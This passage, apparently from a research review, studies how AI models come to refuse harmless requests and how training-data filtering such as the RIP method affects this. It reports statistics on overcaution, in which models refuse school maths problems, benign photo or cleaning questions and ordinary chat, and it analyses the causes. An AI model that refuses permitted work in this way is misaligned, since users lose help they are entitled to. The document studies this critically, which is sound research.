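| Llama 2, no instructions | 29.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| Mistral, safety instructions | 18.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 |
| Mistral, no instructions | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

All three methods ranked the models in the same order, so any of them would do for a rough ranking, but the rates themselves are much less reliable. As a judge, GPT-4 missed most partial refusals, such as an answer that calls killing time unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time at an airport. Keyword search overcounted GPT-4's own refusals, for example by including an answer about disposing of a dead hamster that began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster.

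Keyword search works better when researchers fit it to each model. Cui and colleagues examined 10,000 prompts per model to learn how each one usually phrases refusals. They then used keyword search for the full set of 80,000 prompts and had GPT-4 judge the hard and toxic sets. On samples, the two methods differed by 2.4% for a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3. These small differences suggest that researchers can save money by using keyword search, although both methods could miss the same vague refusals.

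Newer judges agree closely with each other. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, had GPT-4o sort answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and checked its labels against Claude Sonnet 5's on 270 responses. The two agreed on 95.2% of the responses that both labelled, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90. Claude's safety behaviour stopped it from labelling some responses, which may well have been among the harder ones.

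Judges can agree with each other and still be using a poor definition of refusal. Maskey and colleagues used the classification prompt from OR-Bench, which counts an answer as an indirect refusal if it offers alternatives without answering the question. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) used the same classification prompt on a model they had trained to search for information safely, and 12.1% of its answers to 300 OR-Bench prompts were classified as refusals. One of these answers was to a user who wanted harmless compounds that would imitate a dangerous reaction for a YouTube video. The model declined to help imitate dangerous reactions, but offered safe alternatives that would still look impressive. Zhan and colleagues call this answer "arguably informative and helpful", and it is close to what the user had asked for.

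Their other scores suggest that such cases affect the totals. Before the safety training, the same model refused 5.4% of the prompts. The training more than doubled that rate, but the average helpfulness of the model's safe answers stayed at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 4. A version trained without a reward for helpfulness refused 27.3%, and its average fell to 2.96. Refusal rates alone would therefore make the effect of the original safety training look worse than it was. Cui and colleagues themselves call refusal "a false binary" and want finer categories.

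### The same model on different tests

In 2024, a commenter on an online forum tested several models on 200 English WildChat prompts not labeled toxic and on a sample from OR-Bench. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama 3, modified for safety | 9 | 38.5 |

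Claude 3 Opus looks like the most over-cautious model on WildChat, but the modified Llama 3 looks far worse on OR-Bench. The WildChat figures are rough because each prompt changes a model's score by half a point, but the reversal is too large to be sampling error. OR-Bench consists of prompts that resemble harmful ones. A sample of WildChat is mostly everyday requests, which a model can decline for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a missing attachment.

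The modified Llama shows how a general sample can hide a large change. If a share q of prompts are borderline, then

overall refusal rate = q × (rate on borderline prompts) + (1 − q) × (rate on the others)

Suppose the share of borderline prompts, q, is 2%, and the refusal rate on them rises from 4% to 38.5%, as it did on OR-Bench. The overall refusal rate then rises by only 0.7 points, or one or two more refusals in 200 prompts. An experiment on filtering borderline prompts therefore needs a test like OR-Bench to detect the effect, and a sample of real conversations to estimate how often users would notice it.

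Refusal rates can differ even within OR-Bench. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the commenter's sample, but Cui and colleagues found that it refused 91% of the hard set. GPT-4o refused 6.7% of the hard set. Cui and colleagues warn that the hard set exaggerates refusals and that the full 80,000 prompts are a better guide to normal use.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Anthropic's recent models show why it helps to separate what a model refuses from what the surrounding product blocks. In June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 and a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Their system card, the report on abilities and safety tests published with the models, describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

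Fable 5 also came with separate classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that these classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct triggers, so it isn't an over-refusal rate.

Outside testers triggered the classifiers more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that month that Fable 5 switched to the older model on about 8% of the testing company Artificial Analysis's tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so how often users encountered refusals would have depended heavily on the subject.

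Anthropic has since loosened these safeguards. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described a retrained classifier that triggers on many fewer harmless biology questions. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they would still block some harmless uses. Changing a model's training data would not remove these blocks, because they come from a separate classifier.

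The model's own refusals still involve a trade-off in some areas. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. All these results predate Anthropic's 5.2 generation, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. They also concern only Anthropic's models, so they are a poor guide to how often models from OpenAI or Google refuse harmless requests.

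## Does filtering out unsafe, unclear and noisy prompts make a model more helpful?

When Yu and colleagues deleted 77% of a sample of WildChat prompts for the *R.I.P* study, the model they trained on the rest scored higher on all three of the usual helpfulness tests. The deleted prompts included every one they had classed as unsafe and most of those they had classed as low-quality. The study doesn't show that removing these prompts caused the improvement, because the filter also removed thousands of prompts that were neither unsafe nor low-quality. Yu and colleagues report no test of what the trained models refuse.

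### How RIP chooses prompts

RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences) judges a prompt only by the answers a model gives to it. If a user pastes in an article and asks for a three-sentence summary, 64 attempts by the same model will probably all be decent. But when the prompt is half a scene from a story with no request, the model might continue it, summarize it or correct it, and some of those answers will be poor. Yu and colleagues therefore expected the worst answer to a bad prompt to be poor, and much worse than the best one.

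They started with more than 250,000 WildChat prompts. They dropped those that weren't in English and about 70,000 that used the same template to request prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which left 190,000 different opening messages. They used 20,000 of these for their main experiments because adding more brought little further improvement.

The seed model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. A reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers. Write s for the score, c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one. RIP then uses three measurements:

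m₁ = s(r), the score of the rejected answer

m₂ = length(r), the length of the rejected answer

m₃ = s(c) − s(r), the gap in score between the two answers

For the 8B model, the best version of the filter kept a prompt only if

m₁ ≥ 0.126, m₂ ≥ 1,878 and m₃ ≤ 0.042

Each threshold is the median for the 20,000 prompts. The lengths are presumably in characters, so the rejected answer had to be about 300 words long. (The paper's appendix prints the last condition with the sign reversed, but the main text is clear that small gaps are the ones to keep.)

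If the three measurements were unrelated, three cuts at the median would leave an eighth of the prompts, or 2,500. The filter left 4,538 because the measurements are related. A prompt whose worst answer is good has less room for a large gap.

### How much it helped

Yu and colleagues trained the seed model with DPO on either the unfiltered or the filtered pairs. They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 40,000 prompts and 32 answers per prompt. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

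| Model and training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| 8B, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| 70B, before training | – | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| 70B, unfiltered | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

Most of the 8B model's improvement came from unfiltered training, which raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 27.5 points. Filtering added another 9.4. The 70B model gained less from unfiltered training. On Arena-Hard, unfiltered training raised its score by only 3.0 points, and filtering added another 12.4.

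Neither using fewer prompts nor giving longer answers explains the gain. When Yu and colleagues filtered a larger pool until 20,000 prompts passed, the model scored 58.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.4 when trained on 20,000 unfiltered prompts. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter on average after filtering (2,048 characters, down from 2,134).

The gains from filtering depend heavily on the reward model. When Llama 3.1 405B rather than ArmoRM scored the answers, filtering raised AlpacaEval 2 from 40.1 to 44.3, Arena-Hard from 41.1 to 42.5 and WildBench from 42.5 to 43.9. Those gains are less than half as large as the gains with ArmoRM, so some of the headline result may reflect how well the filter suits ArmoRM in particular.

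RIP also worked on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated two existing answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. According to the appendix, the best filter for this dataset used one rule, removing prompts whose rejected answer was shorter than 1,303 characters. It halved the data and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6. Such a big improvement from a crude length rule makes it harder to accept that the filter works by spotting "bad prompts", since plenty of good questions have short answers.

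With the 70B model's answers, 44% of prompts passed the same thresholds that only 23% had passed with the 8B model's answers, presumably because the larger model's worst answers were longer and better. RIP's measure of prompt quality therefore depends partly on which model answers. When Yu and colleagues used the 8B model's answers to choose prompts for the 70B model, the 70B model still scored 64.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.7 on Arena-Hard, well above its results without filtering but below its results when its own answers were used to choose the prompts.

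### Filters that read the prompt

A more obvious way to remove unclear and noisy prompts is to have a strong model read them. Yu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B, which either sorted prompts into useful and not useful or rated them from 0 to 5. They also tried InsTag, which labels each prompt with topics and intentions. One version kept prompts with more labels, treating the number of labels as a sign of complexity, and another kept a varied set. Another filter kept prompts whose chosen and rejected answers shared many words.

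| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 405B, useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 405B, rating from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag, complexity | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| InsTag, variety | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Words shared by the two answers | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
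| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The filter based on ratings from 0 to 5 is the study's most direct test of removing unclear and noisy prompts. It removed about 20% of the data, close to the share that Yu and colleagues separately classed as low-quality. The model's score rose by 2.8 points on Arena-Hard and 3.7 on WildBench but fell by 1.0 on AlpacaEval 2. The benefit is modest, and part of it may be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way.

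RIP's lead over these filters comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2, where it beat the 0-to-5 ratings by 10.4 points. It beat them by only 2.4 points on Arena-Hard and 0.4 on WildBench. For a developer who cared most about the difficult real tasks in WildBench, rating the prompts and deleting the worst fifth would have worked nearly as well as RIP.

### What the filter removed

To find out what kinds of prompts RIP had removed, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B rate WildChat prompts from 1 (useful for training) to 5 (harmful to training). They called a prompt low-quality if both models rated it 4 or 5. The rating instructions asked for clear, specific questions, so "harmful" meant bad for training rather than dangerous.

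To identify unsafe prompts, they had the same two models answer each prompt three times and counted the prompt as unsafe if any answer declined for safety reasons. The table shows how much of each kind remained after filtering with each rule alone and with all three together.

| Rule | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Score of the rejected answer | 10.4% | 0.04% |
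| Length of the rejected answer | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Gap in score | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three (RIP) | 8.9% | 0.00% |

This definition of "unsafe" is based on what two models refuse, so it includes harmless prompts that they refuse by mistake. It is also easy to meet, because if each model declines a harmless question one time in ten, the chance of at least one refusal in six answers is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas could easily be labelled unsafe. The fall from 12.27% to zero therefore shows that RIP removed the prompts that strong models sometimes refuse, but nobody knows how many of those were harmful.

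The filter removed many more prompts than just the low-quality and unsafe ones. Based on the percentages, the original 20,000 prompts included about 4,580 low-quality and 2,450 unsafe ones, and about 400 of the low-quality prompts remained after filtering. Even if no prompt belonged to both groups, they account for only about 6,600 of the 15,462 prompts that RIP deleted, so at least 57% of the deleted prompts were in neither group by the study's definitions. These counts are approximate because the quality ratings covered only the first 10,000 WildChat prompts, but a fairly large error would not change the conclusion.

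Yu and colleagues also looked at groups of similar prompts that filtering mostly removed. One group was 804 passages of script with no request, including scenes with Monika and Natsuki, video game characters who appear often in WildChat. Another group had 279 prompts, mostly story excerpts, also with no request. These prompts are noisy in the ordinary sense, and a developer understandably wouldn't want them.

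Other groups of prompts were clear. In 646 prompts, the user pasted a message and asked for a very short reply to send in a discussion. A good answer is short, so it fails the length rule. Deleting these prompts removes training on being brief when a user asks for it.

A further 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters. In the paper's example, which is crude but harmless, Shrek farts in a swamp and then eats the fish that the smell kills. About 95% of the rejected answers to this group were short and had low scores, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably because Llama tended to avoid writing the stories in detail. If they are right, the filter removed hundreds of harmless prompts because Llama avoided answering them fully.

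The gap rule removed some terse technical requests. One read only "alignment in excel vb.net", which doesn't say what the user wants to align or what has gone wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest that such vague requests draw more varied answers. By contrast, RIP kept a question about being denied access when uploading files to a server by FTP, and a long prompt about an MS-DOS-era computer game in which the user listed exactly what they wanted. Real users ask both kinds of question, and a model still has to respond sensibly to the Excel one. Training a model to ask for the missing details is one way to use such prompts instead of deleting them.

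### Why prompts that the model sometimes refuses disappear

RIP looks at the worst of 64 answers, so a rare refusal can be enough to remove a prompt. If the seed model refuses a prompt with probability q each time and writes N answers independently, then

P(at least one refusal) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

| How often the model refuses | 8 answers | 32 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 47% |
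| 5% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose the seed model answers the question about cleaning products helpfully 95% of the time. With 64 answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one is a refusal. If the reward model gives that refusal the lowest score, it becomes the rejected answer. The refusal is almost certain to be shorter than 300 words, so the prompt would be removed. A filter like this would remove most of the prompts that the model sometimes refuses, including harmless ones that it nearly always answers well.

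This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues didn't count refusals among the 64 answers, but their results fit it. They report that the rejected answers to unsafe prompts are typically short and have low scores, and the length rule alone removed almost all of these prompts. If the gap rule kept half of the 20,000 prompts, as its median threshold implies, about 810 of the 2,450 unsafe prompts passed it and the other two-thirds had gaps above the median. You would expect large gaps when the model helps in some answers and refuses in others, whereas a prompt it always refuses should have a small gap because all 64 answers are much alike.

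The argument fails for prompts where a refusal isn't the worst answer. ArmoRM might score a rambling, mistaken answer lower than a refusal, or score a polite refusal so highly that it becomes the chosen answer. This must have been rare among the prompts left after filtering, because neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 405B refused any of them, but the 8B model may refuse different prompts.

The effect on refusals is harder to predict. A pair with a helpful chosen answer and a rejected refusal teaches the model not to over-refuse if the prompt is harmless, but teaches it to comply with harmful requests if the prompt is harmful. RIP removes both kinds of pair, so compared with unfiltered training it could leave the model refusing more harmless requests and more harmful ones. But the filtered data consists almost entirely of long, full answers, and training on it might make the model more likely to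 answer any request. Testing the finished models on XSTest or OR-Bench would have taken little effort and helped to settle the question.

### Did removing the unsafe prompts cause the gain?

Yu and colleagues never trained a model on data with only the unsafe prompts removed. They also note that their reward has no explicit safety criteria, and they leave safety evaluation to future work. They suggest that filtering might, in the best case, make a model safer, which is a reasonable hypothesis but one they did not test.

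In their appendix, they report testing each rule separately, keeping half the prompts each time. They used ArmoRM to score the trained model's answers to 470 validation prompts. Without a filter, the average score was 0.18305.

| Rule | Unsafe prompts left | Validation score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the rejected answer | 0.02% | 0.18571 | 0.00266 |
| Score of the rejected answer | 0.04% | 0.18566 | 0.00261 |
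| Gap in score | 8.07% | 0.18542 | 0.00237 |

The gap rule left many unsafe prompts in the data and still achieved about 90% of the gain of the other two rules. This suggests that removing unsafe prompts contributed little, because the gap rule should have done noticeably worse if they had been the main problem. The comparison is imperfect, since the three rules also kept different harmless prompts and ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and scored the results, but it is the study's best evidence on this point.

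The gap rule added little to the length and score rules. With only those two, 6,762 prompts remained, and the model scored 57.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 42.3 on Arena-Hard and 45.5 on WildBench, all within a point of the full method. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from requiring a long, high-scoring rejected answer.

The prompts may have been fine, and the bad rejected answers may have been the problem. Yu and colleagues tested this by keeping all 20,000 prompts and replacing each rejected answer with a higher-scoring one, at the 25th percentile of the scores. The model's score rose from 37.9 to 40.7 on Arena-Hard and from 41.5 to 44.5 on WildBench, but was almost unchanged on AlpacaEval 2, at 48.2. The WildBench gain was about three-quarters of the gain from filtering with RIP.

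This option deserves more attention than the paper gives it. If a model refuses a harmless prompt 5% of the time, the answer at the 25th percentile will usually not be a refusal, so the prompt stays in the data with two attempts to help. The model would no longer be taught directly that refusing is worse, but it would still see helpful answers to borderline prompts. These results don't show whether that would reduce over-refusal.

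Filtering also makes the training data more like the tests, because Arena-Hard and WildBench leave out most vague and toxic requests. That could raise the scores even if the model became no better, or slightly worse, at handling what people actually type.

### Generating more prompts like the ones that pass

Yu and colleagues also used the filtered prompts to generate new ones, a method they call Self-RIP. They showed the seed model eight randomly chosen prompts that had passed the filter and asked it to write more in the same style. They collected 20,000 new prompts and filtered those too. For comparison, they used a standard technique called Self-Instruct, doing the same with examples from unfiltered WildChat.

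| Examples shown to the model | New prompts filtered? | Prompts used | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered WildChat | No | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Unfiltered WildChat | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Prompts that passed RIP | No | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Prompts that passed RIP | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

The last row has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the study for an 8B model. But filtering the new prompts lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points and the WildBench score by 2.3. Whether the extra filtering helped therefore depends on which test you trust, which an average of the three scores would hide.

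About 94% of the prompts that the model wrote from filtered examples passed the second filter, while only 34% of real users' prompts passed the equivalent rules. The synthetic prompts are therefore much more uniform in the traits that RIP selects for. They probably include very few borderline requests, which the seed model might either answer or refuse, so a developer who replaced a chat log with them would need to get such requests from somewhere else.

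### Leaving out WildChat altogether

RIP deletes most of a log and keeps the part that a model can answer well. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found in *Tülu 3* that deleting the whole log has a different effect. To test which parts of their training data mattered, they used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of about 939,000 examples, roughly a tenth of them from WildChat, then repeated the training with one source removed. The WildChat examples kept GPT-4's recorded replies.

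| Test | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| Safety average | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 |
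| Average of all 12 tests | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

Without WildChat, scores fell on 10 of the 12 tests. Most of the drops were small, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by about 40%. The overall average fell by 1.2 points, while rerunning the full training with five random seeds changed it by only 0.3, so the loss is probably real. The average also fell, from 29.9 to 28.8, on tests that Lambert and colleagues hadn't used during development.

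This doesn't contradict RIP. Lambert and colleagues removed the good prompts along with the bad, and they trained on GPT-4's answers with SFT instead of on the model's own answers with DPO. Their result shows that real users' prompts are worth having in a general mixture, but not whether the unsafe or unclear ones are.

The rise in the safety average from 93.1 to 95.2 is weak evidence for leaving out chat logs, because a model can get a high average by refusing too much. Only two of the six tests in the average, XSTest and WildJailbreak, include harmless prompts that the model should answer. The other four give credit only for refusing. A model that refused everything would score 100% on those four, 44% on XSTest and between 50% and 90% on WildJailbreak, depending on how the harmless prompts are weighted. Its average would be between 82 and 89, higher than the 75.2 that Meta's own Llama 3.1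 8B Instruct gets.

The model trained without WildChat may therefore have become better at refusing harmful requests, or just more inclined to refuse. Lambert and colleagues don't break down its safety score by test, so we can't tell which. Both are plausible, because WildChat contains some replies in which GPT-4 helped with dubious requests and many ordinary conversations in which it just answered.

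Lambert and colleagues had also removed some unsafe prompts from WildChat because they overlapped with test prompts. When they checked all their training data for such overlap, they found that 54% of the prompts in one jailbreak test matched something in the GPT-4 part of WildChat, probably because users had pasted in the same widely shared jailbreak text. Removing the matches cut that part of WildChat by 5.4%. This made the test fairer, but it means that even their full mixture lacked many of the jailbreaks that WildChat's users had tried.

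The experiment without safety data is a closer test of whether unsafe prompts reduce helpfulness. It removed about 111,000 examples from three collections, covering harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and other requests that a model should decline or correct. The safety average fell by 18.4 points, but AlpacaEval 2 stayed at 12.4 and the other scores rose or fell by about two points at most. Lambert and colleagues concluded that safety data is largely independent of the other training data.

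So a model can train on a large number of unsafe prompts without becoming measurably less helpful on these tests. This result probably looks so different from RIP's because of the answers paired with the prompts. Lambert and colleagues used existing good answers or had GPT-4o write new ones, whereas RIP paired its unsafe prompts with Llama's best and worst attempts, whatever their quality. I wouldn't rely heavily on this comparison, because the prompts also came from different sources, but it fits the evidence from the gap rule that unsafe prompts weren't the main limit on the model's helpfulness.

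### How Olmo 3 screens its chat prompts

Model developers usually combine several filters, and few publish how much each one removes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. To train a version that reasons step by step before answering, the developers had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers to two sets of WildChat prompts. One set had already been used for Tülu 3, and the other was new.

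| | Prompts from Tülu 3 | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 57,407 | 74,997 |
| Removed by the filter that includes the safety check | 14.57% | 48.09% |
| After all filters | 45,917 | 36,417 |

The safety check uses the labels that come with WildChat and removes prompts or responses tagged as unsafe. Those labels probably don't account for the whole 48%, since they cover only about a fifth of conversations in the full WildChat-1M. The same stage removed nothing from most of the other sources, which had no such labels.

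Ettinger and colleagues also sorted prompts by topic and removed or reduced those that were not useful for their model, such as requests for images and excessive numbers of greetings. They report that this improved the model's behavior, but they judged it informally, using questions they wrote themselves. Neither filter comes with a comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered prompts, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

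They did test chat data, starting from 100,000 reasoning examples and adding up to 100,000 from WildChat and a smaller set of volunteer-written conversations. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 19.0 to 38.5 and IFEval from 35.7 to 48.8, although one coding score fell from 35.4 to 28.7. Adding safety data instead produced a surprisingly large share of the AlpacaEval 2 gain, raising the score to 33.0. The starting data contained so little ordinary conversation that almost any kind of request helped, including harmful ones with suitable answers.

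For Olmo 3's preference training, Ettinger and colleagues did almost the opposite of what RIP advises. They took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a tiny model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, to make the rejected answers worse. They filtered only the chosen answers. The 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 43.9 to 50.6 with this training, so a wide gap in quality evidently doesn't spoil a training pair in itself. RIP can use a wide gap to judge a prompt because both answers come from the same model. The gap in Olmo 3 is very little evidence about the prompt, since the developers create it by using two models.

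After removing the tagged prompts from WildChat, Ettinger and colleagues added about 90,000 prompts from the same three safety collections that Tülu 3 used, again with new answers from DeepSeek R1. Olmo 3's training data therefore still includes many unsafe and borderline prompts, but most come from collections that researchers assembled to teach safe behavior, and far fewer come from WildChat's users.

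## Why does safety training make models refuse harmless requests?

Much of the safety data that developers add to chat logs consists of harmful requests paired with refusals. A few hundred such pairs can make a small model much safer. But if developers add too many, or mix in the wrong harmless examples, the model also starts refusing harmless questions.

### How much safety data is too much?

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured both effects. They took 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as harmful questions from a collection Anthropic had built by paying people to provoke bad answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. Bianchi and colleagues then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on each mixture, and got similar results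 with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

A model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions in one test. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The paper highlights a 3% share of safety examples, which is about 600.

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
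| 0 | 0% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8% |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0% |

The win rates come from an early version of AlpacaEval that compared answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and they show no loss of helpfulness at any number of safety examples. But when Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 safe prompts from XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were dangerous. The AlpacaEval win rates don't reveal this problem, which is obvious even though the rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way with only 50 prompts.

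Newer models behave similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper from Huawei, repeated the experiment with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals on Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless borderline prompts ranged from 6% for Llama 3 on one test to 66% for Qwen2.5-7B on the hard OR-Bench prompts.

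One cause may be the proportion of refusals in the training mixture. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, appears to support this. The model's developers increased the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 without adding general data. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the problem.

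The developers then varied only the share of general data, and the pattern disappeared. Over-refusal was 9.2% with both 10% and 60% general data, but 21.2% with 50%. They trained only one model at each level, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of this. Even so, a developer could not have used these results to choose a safe proportion.

Adding more safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) found that a small amount of good safety data greatly reduced harmful compliance in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but adding more sometimes increased it again. The paper suggests that the examples may have covered too few kinds of harm, causing the models to overfit to them.

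Bianchi and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. The models had evidently tied refusal partly to how the request was phrased. This could also explain over-refusal when a harmless request is phrased like harmful ones.

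### How harmless words become refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* develops this idea. Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. The harm is in deceiving people, but the request also mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and it opens with "Can you help me".

The example doesn't identify the deception as the reason for the refusal, so the model can learn to associate every part of the request with refusing. The harmless parts can then trigger a refusal when someone asks for help making an honest product video. The researchers call these parts refusal triggers.

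To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then reworded each sanitized request three times, moving further from the original each time.

One of the harmful requests was for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The sanitized request was for a way to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. The first rewording kept all these details, the second dropped "legally", and the third also dropped the cabinet, leaving "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

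The model was a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had already modified to refuse very little. The researchers trained it to minimize

L = α · Σ loss(refusal, given a harmful request) + (1 − α) · Σ loss(helpful answer, given a harmless request)

Each loss is the negative log-probability of the training answer. The constant α sets the weight of the refusals. With α = 1 the model learns only from refusals, while α = 0.2 gives more weight to the harmless examples. The table shows the model's percentage refusal rate, averaged over all the sanitized requests.

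| Request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitized | 3.63 | 100 | 71.37 |
| First rewording | 3.23 | 100 | 70.56 |
| Second rewording | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Third rewording | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

A model trained only on refusals refuses nearly everything, so the middle column shows little about the effect of wording. In the more useful last column, the model refused 71% of requests that had the same harmless content as its training examples, and this fell to 45% when the wording was least like theirs. The original model also refused the third rewordings less often, but by under two percentage points. In a related experiment on Llama 2, the refusal rate fell from 66.94% to 31.73%.

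So similarity to the training requests clearly matters. But 45% is still very high for questions as bland as the one about office documents, which suggests that refusals extended well beyond particular phrases.

The researchers also used Koala, a set of general chat requests, to compare how a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals represents prompts internally, as lists of numbers its layers compute from the text. The harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered were. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that refusals spread to prompts with similar meanings as well as to prompts that share words with the triggers.

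### Why 248 examples can beat 22,000

If refusal triggers cause over-refusal, the best harmless examples for preventing it should pair those triggers with helpful answers. The researchers tested this by training the modified Llama 3 with two sets of harmless data. One had about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the other had 248 examples built from the sanitized versions of the harmful requests.

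| Test | What the rate counts | Before training (%) | With Alpaca (%) | With matched examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general requests | Refusals | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | Refusals | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| GSM8K, school maths | Refusals | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL-1K, database tasks | Refusals | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard set | Refusals | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
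| SorryBench, harmful requests | Answers | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | Answers | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests | Answers | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

When trained with Alpaca, the model became almost useless, refusing even maths problems written for schoolchildren. It answered nearly all of these problems when trained with about one-ninetieth as many harmless examples. The loss of safety was small by comparison and was mostly on SorryBench, where compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.36% to 7.95%.

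The matched examples did not remove over-refusal, though. The researchers write that their method brings refusals below the level of the original model, but in their results for Llama 3, all five refusal rates were higher than the original model's. The model still refused 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 17% before any safety training. A modified Qwen2.5 refused 52%, compared with 10% before.

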